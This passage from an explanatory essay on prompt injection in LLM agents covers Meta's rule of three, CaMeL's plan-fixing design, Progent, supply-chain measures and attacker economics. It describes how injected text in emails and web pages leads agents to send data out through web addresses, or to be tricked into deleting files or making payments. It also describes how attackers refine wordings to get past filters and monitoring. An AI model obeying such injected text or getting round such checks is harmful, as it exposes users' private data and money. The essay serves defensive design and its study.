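An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision. Willison's third condition covered only communication, but Meta's also covers making changes, so Meta's rule also applies to an agent that could be tricked into deleting files or buying something.

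Maya's company could remove any one of these properties from her assistant. The assistant could read only mail from people she trusts, work without access to private data, or write only to approved recipients unless she had checked the message. Meta gives examples of each choice. A research agent can browse freely if its browser isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems may read only material from known authors. A travel-booking agent that knows a user's private details must ask before booking, and it may visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. This last restriction is aimed at the method in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, where the agent wrote stolen text into a web address.

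The rule is easy to apply and helps designers notice dangerous combinations, but each boundary can fail. EchoLeak sent data out through a service on Microsoft's approved list. An attacker may hijack a trusted colleague's assistant and use it to forward injected text. Meta itself warns that users may confirm an action blindly, and that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as false information in an answer. The rule also treats all changes alike, so it doesn't help a company decide whether an agent's payment limit should be $50 or $50,000.

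### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which one model plans and another reads that content. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example much like the one below.

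Suppose Maya asks her assistant to find a delivery manager's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's delivery. A "privileged" model reads her request but not the email. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the latest email, finds the address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. For the second step, it gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The privileged model never sees the email or the quarantined model's answer. If the email contains an instruction to search for supplier contracts, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can't search for anything and the program has no search step.

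An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. In Willison's earlier design, which had this weakness, the reminder or a confidential document would have gone to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches a label to every value, which, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), records where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted.

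Before each tool use, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the request. Here, the policy might always allow fetching an email but allow sending one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask Maya one specific question, so she is interrupted only when something unusual has happened.

This is the closest existing equivalent of a parameterised query. The quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other, but the commands are fixed before the untrusted text arrives, so rewording the text can't add a new one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing tasks about as well as before. CaMeL's creators claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Because AgentDojo's attacks are old and fixed, a good score would be weak evidence that a detector works. This limitation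 matters less for CaMeL because its protection follows from the structure of the system.

One drawback is that the assistant is less flexible. Maya can't ask it to do whatever a supplier's email requests, because the model that writes the plan isn't allowed to read the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data may affect which branch of a plan the system follows, as long as the plan already contains that branch. If Maya asked the assistant to pay any invoice marked as overdue, an attacker could still send one marked that way, and the payment policy would have to block it. A longer and more flexible plan gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

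Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approvals, and they state that prompt injection is "not fully solved". CaMeL protects the plan but not the data that passes through it if the policies are too loose, and Maya again has to approve forty requests a day if they are too strict.

CaMeL doesn't protect against a false summary either. If Maya asks what an email is about, the quarantined model's answer goes to her, and she is entitled to read it. The Barracuda phishing emails, which only needed the assistant to mislead its user, could therefore still succeed. The design also doesn't help if someone steals the assistant's access keys or publishes a malicious version of the interpreter.

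Other designs involve similar trade-offs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system that also controls where information may flow. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a paper whose patterns all defend against prompt injection by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, is more flexible because a model can widen the list of permitted actions during the task. That model bases its decisions partly on what the tools return, so a stranger's text can influence the rules. Progent's creators attacked this weak point while simulating a user who approved every request, and reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*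 (2026). An independent replication with an open model also found that attacks succeeded less often with Progent switched on. These results are much better than the detectors' results, but far fewer people have tried to break Progent.

### Keeping strangers out of the software

None of these measures would have protected an open Ollama server, because attackers could use it without deceiving a model. The remedies for exposed servers are old and mostly cheap, and the cases in earlier sections show what each can and can't do.

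| Measure | Attack it would have stopped or limited | Attack it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a key | Strangers using open Ollama servers | Theft of the key from a program's memory |
| Keeping a server off the public internet | Scanners finding a LiteLLM gateway | The March 2026 LiteLLM release |
| Installing fixes quickly | The SQL injection in LiteLLM | MOVEit, which had no fix when the attacks began |
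| Fixing the exact version of each package | The March 2026 LiteLLM release | A malicious version that someone chooses to install |
| Short-lived credentials | Later use of keys stolen by malicious packages | Malware that can still collect new keys |

Quick patching conflicts with fixing package versions, since one means installing new code at once and the other means not doing so. Waiting a week before installing ordinary releases would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Nx and Amazon Q, which were all discovered within six days. It would not have helped against SolarWinds, whose malicious updates went unnoticed for months. The same delay would have been dangerous for LiteLLM's SQL injection vulnerability, because the first recorded attempt to exploit it came less than six days after the developers published their warning. It therefore makes sense to delay feature releases but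 install security fixes immediately.

Short-lived credentials help because thieves need time to sort what they have stolen. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026. In the October attack, they began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. OpenAI's guide recommends limiting credentials to one task and keeping them out of the model's context window, so that an injected instruction can't make the model repeat them. It also warns that stopping an agent doesn't cancel the access it has already received. Someone responding to an attack therefore has to revoke that access as well as stop the agent.

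Tools also need checking after installation. An update may let a read-only connector change data, and an agent could start using that ability before anyone notices. The guide advises companies to block new functions until the person responsible has reviewed them.

### Attackers who move on and attackers who stay

Willison argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" because an attacker needs only one success. This is right about a determined attacker but much too strong for an untargeted one.

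In the earlier example, an injection costs $3,000 to prepare and send to a million assistants and earns $50 from each of 200 victims. If all the assistants get a filter that stops 95% of injected texts, the average number of victims falls to 10, and the attacker earns $500, for a net loss of $2,500. Any filter that stops more than 70% would make the attack unprofitable. The crude override phrases on public web pages are among the easiest injections for filters to catch.

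A targeted attacker might spend $5,000 studying one company's invoice assistant, with a 20% chance of success. The same filter lets through one wording in 20, so if each new wording costs $10, getting past it adds about $200. With a payment limit of $50,000, the filter only reduces the attacker's expected profit from $5,000 to $4,800. Lowering the limit to $20,000 would turn that profit into an expected loss of $1,000, even with no filter.

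Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool requests may reveal it early. If each blocked wording has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack, the attacker has only about a 51% chance of getting past the filter before being stopped. But an attacker who can buy the same detector may refine the attack in private, and the victim would then see only the wording that works.

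Untargeted attackers can adapt too. Someone who sells injection tools could find one wording that passes a popular filter and supply it to every customer, just as a text tested on a shared model works on many products. Basic measures therefore depend partly on attackers having easier victims elsewhere. If an Ollama server requires a key, most intruders will move on to an open one, which is much easier to use, and have no reason to return. But a state that wants one ministry's correspondence can't switch to another victim.

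### Can prompt injection be solved?

In August 2025, Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that no AI agent was secure against these attacks. Eleven months later, The Decoder suggested in a headline about Opus 5 that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. The large developers and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre hold views between these two, and all expect the problem to last.

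OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Gavish wrote for Google that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate it, and warns buyers about any product that claims to stop it.

They disagree more about what to do. OpenAI's post focuses mostly on finding attacks and retraining the model, with the goal that users can trust an agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". David C focuses on limiting what the system can do, and adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's post offers that advice, which is unsurprising because both companies sell agents. But OpenAI's guide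 of August 2026 is much closer to David C's position than its earlier post. It calls instructions to the model a weak defence and recommends limits that hold when the agent is mistaken, which are similar to the limits companies put on the payments even a competent colleague can make alone.

Part of the dispute is about the word "solved". Programmers solved SQL injection with a method that works for every possible input. Tests cannot establish that for a language model, because they can show only that certain attackers failed. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about defences in general. By that standard, Opus 5 has not solved prompt injection, however good its figures are. Someone who runs a shopping agent might accept a lower standard, as banks do with card fraud, and ask only that losses stay small and rare. Attack success rates fell during 2026, after David C wrote, which makes this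 a reasonable hope for low-value tasks.

The evidence favours managing the risk for an assistant that reads mail from anyone and can act on whatever it finds, because attackers who adapt still get through and may need only a few successes. But for a narrow task whose steps can be fixed beforehand and whose payments can go only to approved accounts, a design like CaMeL can already rule out some thefts, even when the attacker's text completely misleads the model.
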